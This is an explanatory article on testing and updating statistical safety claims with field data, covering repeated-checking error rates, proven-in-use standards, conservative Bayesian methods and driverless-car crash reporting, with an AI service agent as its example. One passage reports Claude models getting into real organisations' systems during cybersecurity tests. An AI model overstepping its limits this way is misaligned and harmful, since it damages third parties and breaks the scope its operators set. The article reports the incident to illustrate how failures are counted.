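# Anytime-Valid Tests and Field Data for Updating Statistical Safety Claims

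## What a statistical safety claim is, and why repeated checking is a problem

A statistical safety claim states that a named system, in stated conditions, fails no more often than a stated limit. It comes with a level of confidence because nobody can observe a failure rate directly. The first evidence usually comes from tests before release. Once the system is in service, field data, the record of what it did in real use, can support, weaken or overturn the claim. Field data arrive gradually, and people check them as they arrive, but the usual statistical tests do not allow for this repeated checking.

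The claim is normally part of a larger argument, called a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's glossary entry *Safety Case* defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Car makers and healthcare organisations adopted them later, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks for advanced AI. Feakins, Habli and Morgan object that safety cases for AI concentrate on the moment of release, whereas engineers in older industries maintain theirs until the system is retired. Under the older approach, evidence from service is part of the argument from the start. Some engineers go further and build dynamic safety cases, with claims linked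 to live data.

A safety case needs statistics wherever its argument depends on how often something goes wrong. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which an organisation estimates a system's risk score at 0.18, compares it with an approved threshold of 0.25 and accepts the system. The comparison would look the same whether the estimate came from a hundred uses or a million. A statistical claim must also account for how much data supports the estimate, and most of the terms below serve that purpose.

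### The terms, and an example

Suppose a company runs an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for customers, such as changing bookings, issuing refunds and correcting account records. The company claims that the agent has fewer than 1 serious failure per 10,000 tasks. The agent handles 1,000 tasks a day, and the operator checks the running count of serious failures every morning. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, a serious failure would occur every ten days on average.

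A failure is the kind of event that the claim limits, which for an agent is different from an unfinished task. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that configure computer networks, sorts runs into clean successes, dangerous successes (the new service works but the agent damaged something else), clean failures and destructive failures. A claim about serious failures has to count the dangerous successes and can leave out the clean failures. Some serious failures look like ordinary service at the time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot confidently gave a customer wrong information, and the customer took the airline to a tribunal. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) says that measuring a rate of unsafe actions requires a written rule for what is unsafe, a named person or group who applies it, and a measure of how well the labellers agree.

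Exposure is the amount of use in which failures could have occurred. The agent's exposure after 30 days is 30,000 tasks. For a car, exposure might be measured in miles, and for a nuclear protection system it is measured in demands, the occasions on which the system has to act. The failure rate is the number of failures per unit of exposure. When failures are rare, the observed rate can differ a good deal from the true rate. For example, an agent with a true rate of 1 serious failure in 10,000 tasks will have no serious failures in about a third of 10,000-task stretches.

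Operating conditions are the inputs, users and surroundings a system encounters, and how often each occurs. If the company opens its agent to corporate clients with more complicated accounts, the true failure rate may rise even if the software stays the same. Such statistical arguments typically assume that the failure rate is constant and that one task's outcome does not affect the next. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* lists sensitivity to both assumptions as a weakness of the method. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives statistical certificates for the risk posed by AI agents, warns that the main danger of such certificates is that people will read them as unconditional safety claims.

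### Two tests, facing opposite ways

In a hypothesis test, an analyst assumes that some statement is true and calculates the p-value, which is the probability, under that assumption, of data at least as extreme as those observed. If the p-value is 5% or less, the analyst rejects the statement. This rule rejects a true statement at most 5% of the time, and that figure is the test's error rate. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) stresses that the p-value is not the probability that the statement is true, and that a failure to reject does not show that the statement is true.

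The second warning matters a great deal here, because an analyst can test a safety claim from either side.

The supporting test starts from the pessimistic hypothesis that the failure rate is at or above the limit. Rejecting this hypothesis supports the safety claim. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026), a paper on automatic control, uses a hypothesis of the same form, that the probability of an event is at least some fixed value. If the AI service has no serious failure in its first 30,000 tasks (30 days), the operator can only just reject at the 5% level, because the chance of seeing no failures in that many tasks is 4.98% at a true rate of 1 in 10,000. A single failure in that period would prevent rejection.

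The alarm test starts from the hypothesis that the failure rate is at or below the limit, so rejecting it is a warning that the claim is false. If the failure rate is exactly at the limit, the operator should expect three serious failures in 30,000 tasks. Six or more would occur about 8% of the time and seven or more about 3%, so rejecting the hypothesis at the 5% level requires at least seven failures.

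With one to six failures after 30 days, neither test rejects, and the record is consistent with a service that meets its limit or one that misses it. An operator who cites the absence of an alarm as evidence of safety has confused the two tests. This mistake is easy to make in the first weeks, when there is too little exposure for the alarm to detect much.

A confidence bound gives the same information as a test, but in the form of a rate. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) describes a confidence interval as the set of values that a test would not reject. The 95% upper bound is therefore the highest failure rate that the test would not reject. With no failures in 30,000 tasks, it is just under 1 per 10,000, and with one failure it rises to about 1.6 per 10,000. Seven failures would put the 95% lower bound at about 1.1 per 10,000, above the limit. The 95% means that,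 over many studies run to a fixed plan, bounds calculated this way fall on the correct side of the true rate at least 95% of the time.

Mistakes have different consequences in the two tests. In the supporting test, a wrong rejection declares an unsafe service safe, and customers bear the harm. A missed rejection there delays the company's claim until it gathers more exposure. In the alarm test, a wrong rejection takes a sound service offline or has engineers looking for a fault that does not exist, and if this happens often, staff will learn to ignore the alarm. A missed rejection leaves an unsafe service running.

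Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, show how such costs should set the threshold. Take the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under the alternative than under the hypothesis. The analyst should reject once it reaches

(prior odds in favour of the hypothesis) × (cost of a wrong rejection ÷ cost of a missed one).

If the company initially thinks both possibilities are equally likely, and wrongly certifying the agent would be 100 times as bad as a delay, the supporting test should require a factor of 100. In the alarm test, a missed rejection is often the worse mistake, so a much lower threshold can be right. Using 5% for both tests is a convention with no mathematical basis.

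### What daily checking does to the error rate

The 5% guarantee covers one look, at an amount of exposure that the analyst chose beforehand. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes that, for deployed systems, an ordinary p-value requires a sample size fixed in advance, so peeking invalidates the test. The operator of the AI service checks every morning until the test rejects, then acts on the rejection. Each extra look can only raise the overall chance of a wrong rejection.

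Armitage, McPherson and Rowe worked out the size of the effect in 1969. According to Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*, doctors got an accessible version five years later, when McPherson published a two-page note showing that ten looks raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulated the chance of at least one false rejection when the analyst tests at the 5% level at equally spaced points:

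| Number of looks | Chance of a false rejection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

Five looks at one growing record give less than the 23% that five separate experiments would give, because each look includes all the data from the earlier ones.

The surprising result in the last row comes from chance, which moves the running total of results above and below what the hypothesis predicts. The typical size of these swings grows with the data, and the test's threshold grows in step. But occasional swings are much larger than typical, and if the record never ends, one will eventually cross the threshold. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, use the old name for this, "sampling to a foregone conclusion". Johari and colleagues encountered the problem in commercial website experiments,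 where customers watch a dashboard and stop at the first significant result. They reproduce a dashboard from a trial that compared a page with an identical copy of itself, and it still crosses the 95% line.

Pocock's figures are for continuous measurements, such as blood pressure, though he reports broadly similar results for other kinds of data. Recent simulations agree with them fairly well. Patra and Jha found false positives in 37.6% of simulated two-group studies with 100 looks. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), which used yes/no data from a fair coin, found a rate of 16.5% with five looks at unequal intervals. Repeated testing can produce fewer false positives with counts, because a count changes in whole steps and many of the looks cannot change the verdict. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli’s* (2014) re-simulated the coin-tossing part of the 1969 paper, testing after every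 toss, and found a false rejection in about 23% of runs by the hundredth toss.

Repeated checking is less of a problem for serious failures, which are rarer than heads, but it is still a problem. Suppose the AI service's true rate of serious failures is exactly 1 in 10,000 and tasks are independent. An operator who runs the ordinary alarm test each morning will reject the claim if there have been two failures by day 3, three by day 8, four by day 13, five by day 19, six by day 26 or seven by day 30. The chance of at least one of these happening is about 12%, compared with 3% for a single test on day 30.

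The supporting test's chance of a false rejection grows more slowly. The operator can first reject on day 30 if there have been no failures, which has a 5% chance. If there has been a failure by then, the operator can reject on day 48 with one failure in total, on day 63 with two, on day 78 with three or on day 92 with four. By day 92, the total chance of a false rejection has also reached about 12%. The claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 tasks is false for this service, yet about 12 in every 100 such companies would by then have been able to announce that the data supported it. An assessor who receives only the final figures, say four failures in 92,000 tasks and a p-value below 5%, cannot tell such a company from one that planned a single test on day 92. Ramdas and Wang note the same problem in science, where articles rarely report that the researchers peeked, perhaps because the researchers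 do not know that it matters.

Operators cannot reasonably be told to avoid checking results early. Pocock observed that cancer researchers generally consider it unethical to wait for every patient's result before drawing any conclusion, and an operator who ignored a run of serious failures until day 30 would be hard to defend. Pocock's remedy was to use a stricter threshold at each look. A threshold of 1.58% for five planned looks, or 1.06% for ten, keeps the overall error rate at 5%. But the analyst has to set the number of looks in advance, and a service with no planned end date has no fixed number. E-processes remove that requirement. They are running measures of evidence that stay valid whenever the analyst stops. They are not yet routine in AI monitoring. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, reported repeated calls for guidance on methods after three workshops on monitoring AI systems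 in service.

An operator or assessor needs more than a valid test, and has to work through the steps in order because an early error carries through to the rest. They first ask what a record of safe operation is worth, including whether good service elsewhere can justify a new use, as proven-in-use arguments assume. Next they establish what counted as a failure in the log and how many failures went unrecorded. They then choose a test and its threshold. After that, they work out what the result means if the users, the tasks or the software changed during data collection. Finally, they decide whether to keep the claim, narrow it, or withdraw it and perhaps the system too.

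## How much a record of safe operation can prove

When a system has run for some time without failing, its failure rate could still be well above zero, and an assessor needs to know how far above. Suppose the system fails with probability p on each task and that tasks are independent. The chance of n tasks in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

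(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the AI service's limit of 1 in 10,000, it gives the 30,000 failure-free tasks that the supporting test required. Ladkin's *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (2015) gives a multiplier of 4.6 for 99% confidence, so the operator would need 46,000 failure-free tasks.

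### Very low failure rates

Supporting a limit ten times lower requires ten times as many tasks. To claim fewer than 1 serious failure in a million tasks, the company would need three million tasks with no serious failure, which would take more than eight years at 1,000 a day. Few companies would leave an AI agent unchanged for that long.

Two papers from 1993 made this difficulty well known, one by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini and one by Ricky Butler and George Finelli. Their best-known example is civil aviation, where regulators want the probability of some catastrophic failures to be about 1 in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single copy of the software. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, give the number of commercial jets worldwide as 27,012.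 If every one of them carried the same software and flew 3,000 hours a year, accumulating those hours would still take 37 years.

Littlewood and Strigini also reached a discouraging result about predicting future performance. Suppose an assessor has no initial opinion about the failure rate and treats every value as equally likely. After n failure-free tasks, the chance that the next m are also failure-free is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). When m equals n and both are large, this is about one half. So after thirty clean days, the operator of the AI service has only about an even chance of thirty more. For a 99% chance of another clean month, the operator would need about three million clean tasks.

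Many safety systems have easier targets. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) recounts the licensing of the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. The original requirement was a probability of failure on demand no higher than 1 in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported it. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardwired system backed up the software. Engineers later supported that figure with extensive testing on realistic demands. Demonstrating 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence takes about 4,600 demands without a failure.

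Road deaths are a harder case. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. They put the human rate at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Three thousand would take five months, so the mileage required no longer makes the claim impractical to test on its own.

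The other conditions are harder to meet. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a second raises it to about 578 million. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, add that the redesign after a fatal crash could make the earlier data obsolete. Strictly, all the miles should come from one version of the software, so an operator that updates its cars every few months would have to drive the whole distance between two updates. Otherwise, it cannot support a fatality claim from mileage alone. Waymo's published comparisons with human drivers mostly count more common events, such as injuries.

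Zhao and colleagues offer a partial way around this. If a car's safety depends mostly on a simple subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a stop, overall reliability may stay roughly constant while the driving software changes. They call this a first approximation, since new driving software also changes the situations the subsystem has to handle.

### What the standards require of a proven-in-use argument

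A supplier with a long record in one use will often want to rely on it in another. Two standards set terms for this: IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for road vehicles. IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. An annex on pre-developed software, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, lists the failure-free history needed at each level. At 95% confidence the figures are:

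| Level | Failures per demand | Clean demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 300 million |
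| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 3 billion |

Every entry in the table comes from applying the rule of three to the stricter end of the band. The AI service's limit is the strict end of SIL 3, for which the table gives 30,000 demands. Ladkin uses the lenient end and gets figures a tenth as large. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a guide from the chipmaker Analog Devices, suggests a reason for using the stricter end: one component is usually only part of a safety function and should take up only a tenth of the permitted failure rate.

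ISO 26262 requires 70% confidence, which lowers the multiplier from 3 to 1.2. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives limits of one incident per billion hours for level D, the most critical automotive level, and ten per billion for level C, the next level down. Demonstrating those limits requires 1.2 billion and 120 million hours without an incident, respectively. Lower on the scale, demonstrating a limit of one incident per 10 million hours requires 12 million.

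The European railway standard EN 50129 is far more lenient on hours, recommending a million hours of operation and at least two years' experience with different equipment for SIL 3 and 4. Schäbe and Braband (2015) complain in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* that the standard gives no further explanation. A million hours without a failure supports a 95% upper bound of 3 failures per million hours, which by IEC 61508's table is too little even for SIL 1. The recommendation makes sense only alongside other evidence, and EN 50129 also calls for a safety analysis and detailed records of even minor changes.

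Accumulating enough operating hours is often easier than meeting the other requirements. The 61508 Association's *Proven in Use* (2023) requires the user to have a formal system for collecting reliability data that separates safe from dangerous failures, evidence that the new application is clearly comparable, and evidence of how the manufacturer controls quality and versions. IEC 61508 also requires an impact analysis of every difference between the old and new surroundings, according to Analog Devices. For machine learning, *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) interprets the rules to mean that the compiled software and the processor must be exactly the same, with a record of perhaps a year or more. The supplier cannot retrain the model, so an AI company that changes its model every few months would struggle to use this route at all.

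Ladkin shows why the conditions must be so strict. Some critical software stops performing its safety function when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred in the old use but occasionally occurs in the new one, the old record would give the wrong failure rate, even though the two sets of inputs are almost identical. In another case, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS, but the software soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

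Ladkin also considers a client who wants to run a SIL 3 function on an operating system with 100 million failure-free hours in its logs. An operating system's behaviour depends on everything that has happened since it started, so the sensible unit of exposure is a whole run from start-up to shutdown. A run's exact inputs will almost never recur. Ladkin concludes that a statistical demonstration is close to infeasible, although the IEC annex names operating systems as a particularly suitable use. For automated vehicles, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) similarly concludes that the fidelity of operational evidence limits the claims an assessor can justify.

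### Whether software failures have a rate at all

Some engineers reject the whole approach because metal parts wear out at measurable rates, whereas a program that fails on some input will fail on it every time. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a mailing-list reply to Littlewood, Tudor (2015) concluded that software "either works [in the context of use] or it doesn't". Standards bodies are also divided. IEC 61508 accepts statistical evidence about software, while DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, warns that its software levels do not imply failure rates.

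Littlewood, Ladkin and their colleagues accept that software fails systematically. Bishop and colleagues explain that the uncertainty is about which inputs cause failure and when they will occur in service. If those inputs arrive unpredictably, failures do too, and a probability can describe them. Schäbe and Braband add that only a physical system running software can fail, not the software itself.

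Daniels and Tudor's better objections concern the assumption that the probability of failure stays the same from one run to the next. They imagine a program with a counter that overflows after 65,535 successful runs, making the next run certain to fail. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without failing and then fail on 29 February 2020.

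Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that both examples break the rules of the method. An analyst must first define a trial, with a known starting state and a definite outcome, and then argue that no trial affects the next. The counter carries information from run to run, so the runs are not independent. Resetting the memory before each run would make them independent. In the other example, the date is an input, and nobody can draw conclusions about inputs that have never occurred.

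This is logically correct but much less useful in practice, because an engineer has to know about the counter or the date before excluding it. Ladkin himself describes a ship's radar that stopped working when experimenters jammed GPS signals in the North Sea. The manufacturer had said that the radar did not use GPS, but one small component did.

The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Daniels and Tudor allow that the assumption might hold for a simple interlock with no stored state. Ladkin agrees that nobody should take numbers from the IEC table without further work. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, agree that statistics cannot establish 1 in a billion before a system enters service. The two sides disagree mainly about the alternative. Daniels and Tudor would rely on the aviation standard and on formal methods,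 which prove properties of a program mathematically. They say that in nearly thirty years no airliner in passenger service has been lost because software developed to that standard failed to implement its requirements.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is itself a loose statistical argument. To complete it, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most such systems achieved the target and that they did so because they followed the standard. The wording also excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, because Daniels and Tudor count that software as having correctly implemented unsafe requirements. A safety claim about the aircraft would have to include the crashes.

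Avoiding statistics also has a drawback. Ladkin describes a company whose industrial sensors have had no software-related failure in decades but predate IEC 61508. Under a strict reading of the standard, the company would have to rewrite the software, replacing a program that has a long record with one that has almost none.

Tudor's objection is weaker for an AI agent, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random and can handle a request correctly once and wrongly the next time. The objection about stored state matters more, because if the agent keeps notes between tasks, one bad note could spoil many later tasks. The operator can start every task from the same blank state, or count a longer stretch of work as one trial.

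### Using what was known before release

The rule of three ignores everything the company learned before release, such as test results or a proof that part of the system is correct. Bayesian inference can include this evidence. The assessor states a prior, which is a probability for each possible failure rate, and then updates it as data arrive. But few people can honestly give a probability for every possible rate. Analysts often use a convenient formula for the rest, and when there are few or no failures, the choice of formula can determine the result.

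Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires only beliefs that the assessor can defend. It then finds the worst result that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give. Suppose the claimed limit on the probability of a serious failure is 1 in 10,000 per task, and the AI company's assessor is 90% confident before release that the probability is at most 1 in 100,000. The agent then completes 10,000 tasks without a serious failure.

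The worst case puts the whole 90% at exactly 1 in 100,000. Of the rates in the good range, this one makes a clean record least likely, at 0.905, so the record does least to confirm it. The remaining 10% goes just above 1 in 10,000. There the claim is false, but the chance of a clean record, 0.368, is as high as it can be for a false claim. The worst case puts nothing between the two points, because the claim would be true there. The confidence in the claim is then

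(0.9 × 0.905) ÷ (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368) = 0.957

Zhao and colleagues proved that two-point priors of this kind give the worst case. On their own, 10,000 clean tasks would support the claim with only 63% confidence. With the prior belief, the assessor reaches 95% after about 8,300 tasks instead of 30,000. An assessor who began 10% confident would need about 57,000. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for road deaths, where the goal was to be a hundred times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident of the goal beforehand needs 69 million fatality-free miles, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

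The prior therefore matters as much as the record. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple, separately verified safety subsystem could justify a strong prior. For example, if the AI company has ordinary code that caps refunds and blocks risky account changes, and that code covers every kind of serious failure, a 90% prior may be reasonable. If the company picks 90% because its engineers like the agent, it has assumed its conclusion. The resulting 0.957 is also a degree of belief, which differs from the error-rate guarantee of an ordinary test.

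This assessor can never claim a rate below 1 in 100,000, however long the record, because the stated belief does not distinguish between rates in the good range. Bishop and colleagues can support claims of lower rates by adding a belief that the software may have no relevant faults at all. They argue that, for a simple, formally verified program, experts will find this belief easier to defend than one about a tiny failure rate. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) proposed an experiment to test the theory behind such arguments.

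The worst case depends on what the assessor wants to predict. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives it for the chance that software gets through a given number of further demands without failing. With a prior that treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, 4,602 demands without a failure give a 99% chance of surviving another 46. If the assessor will commit to only three facts about that prior, the assessor needs about ten times as many, 46,861 in one of the paper's examples.

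Failures are much more damaging. Under the ordinary prior, one failure roughly doubles the total, to 9,229 demands. The AI company's assessor, who stated only a single belief, would be worse off. A near-perfect system would almost never fail, so in the worst case one failure eliminates the 90% entirely. The other 10% can then be placed at a failure probability close to 1, and the guaranteed chance of surviving any future demand falls to zero. To avoid this, the assessor must also have evidence that rules out very high failure rates. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that, after a repair, keeping the failure in the count and assuming the repair changed nothing is more conservative than starting a fresh count.

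### When a longer clean record lowers confidence

All these calculations assume that tasks are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for doubt about that assumption with a model that has two unknowns, the overall failure probability x and the probability λ that a task fails if the previous one failed. If λ equals x, tasks are independent. If λ is larger, failures and successes both come in clusters. In the extreme case, λ = 1, the first outcome repeats forever, so a system with a failure probability just over 1 in 10,000 would have a 99.99% chance of a clean record of any length.

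Salako and Zhao considered three assessors with different priors, each with a 5% suspicion that successes cluster in this way. As the clean record grew, worst-case confidence first rose almost as fast as it does under independence, then levelled off and fell towards zero. They proved that any such suspicion, however small, eventually makes confidence fall like this under the smooth priors they studied. Suspecting the opposite, that failures and successes tend to alternate, made no visible difference.

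A simplified version of the AI service shows how this can happen. Keep 90% on a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 and put 9% just above the limit. Put the last 1% on the possibility that the agent breaks its limit but the log misses every failure. Confidence in the claim then changes as follows:

| Tasks without a recorded failure | Confidence that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 95% |
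| 30,000 | 98% |
| 300,000 | 82% |
| 500,000 | 38% |

Even the good agent should have about three serious failures in 300,000 tasks. If none appears, a broken log begins to look like the more likely explanation. Salako and Zhao give two realistic versions of this problem: tests that are easier than real use, and a checker that misses failures. They want the assessor to investigate such causes before relying on the record. Their preliminary results suggest that confidence falls much less if the assessor gives some probability to the software having no faults, since fault-free software could produce an endless clean record even when the tests and the checker are sound.

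### Expanding in stages

A company can use a clean record to justify a larger deployment, then use the record from that deployment to justify a still larger one. In *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety from Past Safe Operation* (2022), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini analysed how much confidence this kind of cautious deployment can give early on, when nobody can yet show that an automated vehicle meets its long-term target. They found the approach substantially sound in the right circumstances, and gave formulas for how much confidence each safe period adds.

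Salako and Muhammad's formula shows how it might work for the AI service. With the same 90% belief, and tasks again independent, the worst-case chance of at least one serious failure in the first 1,000 tasks is about 11%. Most of that comes from the 10% of belief that doesn't count in the agent's favour. The company could have staff approve each action during this stage, so that a failure would do little harm. After 1,000 clean tasks, the worst-case chance of a failure in the next 1,000 is 3.6%. If the company went straight to another 10,000, it would be 16%. More than half of that 16% comes from the possibility that the agent is good, because even an agent that fails once in 100,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in 10,000.

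The size of each deployment stage should depend on how many tasks the agent has already completed without a serious failure, and on how many failures the company could tolerate even from a good agent. Each stage also has to resemble the next, because a company that tests an agent on simple booking changes learns little about how it will handle refunds. Staff approval can also hide failures if a reviewer corrects a bad action and nobody records it. The first 1,000 tasks count as evidence only if the log includes every serious failure that would have happened without the reviewer.

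## Defining a failure and finding the failures that occurred

A failure can be missing from a log because nobody had decided that such events counted, or because nobody noticed it. The operator can prevent the first problem by writing down what counts as a failure before the count starts. Some failures will always go unnoticed, so the operator also has to estimate how many are missing from the log.

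### What to settle before counting

The AI company might define a serious failure as any action by the agent that costs someone more than $500, or that destroys or exposes account data. It should settle this definition before anyone sees the field data, because after a bad week staff will find reasons not to count a $510 mistake as serious. If the company also tracks minor failures, they need a separate limit and count.

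Defining a failure as a crash leaves out other ways driverless cars can fail. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, collects reports of their crashes, but in July 2026 it also demanded that companies stop their vehicles driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances, according to Popa's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (2026). By November, regulators were investigating whether a Waymo software fix had worked, because robotaxis were still illegally passing stopped school buses, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Neither failure has to end in a crash, so a company could have an excellent crash record and still have both problems.

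The company also has to choose a unit of exposure and keep to it. If customers make three requests in a typical conversation, counting conversations instead of tasks makes the agent's failure rate look three times as high. A surge of questions about opening hours would lower the rate per task without making refunds any safer, because the agent can hardly lose anyone $500 when answering them.

Each log entry must also include the model's version, instructions and tools, and the type of customer and task, because an analyst can combine groups later but cannot separate them without this information.

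One fault can cause many failures. Suppose a bad update makes the agent pay 1,000 refunds twice in one afternoon. A claim about failures per task has to count all 1,000. But the tests described so far assume that tasks are independent, and these failures reveal little more about the agent's other faults than a single one would. Counting them as one incident fits that assumption better, but the claim then limits incidents and needs a second limit on how much damage one incident can do. Grouping failures also lets the company shrink its count, since staff could blame almost any two failures of a language model on the same cause, such as misreading a request. The company should record the number of failures and the number of incidents, and write the grouping rule in advance.

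The choice matters even when there are few failures. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six in which its Claude models had got into the systems of real organisations. Four of the six affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents (quoted in Willison, 2026). The failure rate is about one in 23,500 runs if each affected run is counted, or one in 47,000 if each incident is counted.

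### The US crash-reporting rules

National data on driverless crashes come from an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A driverless car that touched nothing still counts as involved in a crash if its braking or steering allegedly contributed. The company must report a crash if the automated system was running at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand, so a crash must still be reported if the system handed control to a person just before impact.

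Until 16 June 2025, companies had to report driverless cars' contacts however small the damage. Now they have five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, if a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, if an airbag deploys, or if a vehicle needs towing. They report other crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that figure, they report only if the driverless car was the sole vehicle involved or if it struck something. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary, points out that companies no longer have to report a crash in which another vehicle hits a driverless car, if the damage is under $1,000 and nothing more serious happens. The number of reported crashes could therefore fall in mid-2025 without any change in the driving.

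The new version also ended the monthly report from companies with no crashes, so when a company sends nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it had no crashes or failed to report the ones it had.

Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so most of the crash counts have no matching exposure data. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep confidential three items that an assessor of a safety claim would want: the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash.

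The number of crashes a company reports also depends on how many it learns about. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the page that accompanies the data, warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on owners to report them. This matters most for driver-assistance systems in privately owned cars, where the manufacturer may never hear of a crash. Ranking those manufacturers by reported crashes would penalise the ones best at detecting crashes.

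### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

In July 2026 Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, tried to make a fair comparison from these data in *Rise of the machines*. They started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm hitting a car. They also dropped two that had no usable description, which left 736.

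Most of these were too minor to compare with police records of human crashes. The researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its side. They answered yes for 80 crashes, maybe for 79 and no for 577. To be cautious, they included the maybes, for a total of 159 crashes, or 22%. Waymo vehicles accounted for 89 of these, 64 of them with no human driver.

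Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the researchers could calculate a rate for Waymo alone. They compared it with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, leaving out freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not then use:

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
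| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The 95% interval for the overall difference runs from 60% to 75% lower. The Austin figure means very little, because two crashes in 555,000 miles are consistent with anywhere from 87% below the human rate to almost four times that rate.

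The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement of what to count. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736 crashes. Counting all 372 would give 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate, but would compare incidents as minor as scratched bumpers with crashes that people reported to the police. Counting only the 25 that the researchers marked as a definite yes would put Waymo 88% below the human rate. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each crash, and they discussed any without that agreement, but they describe the coding as subjective and perhaps the study's main limitation.

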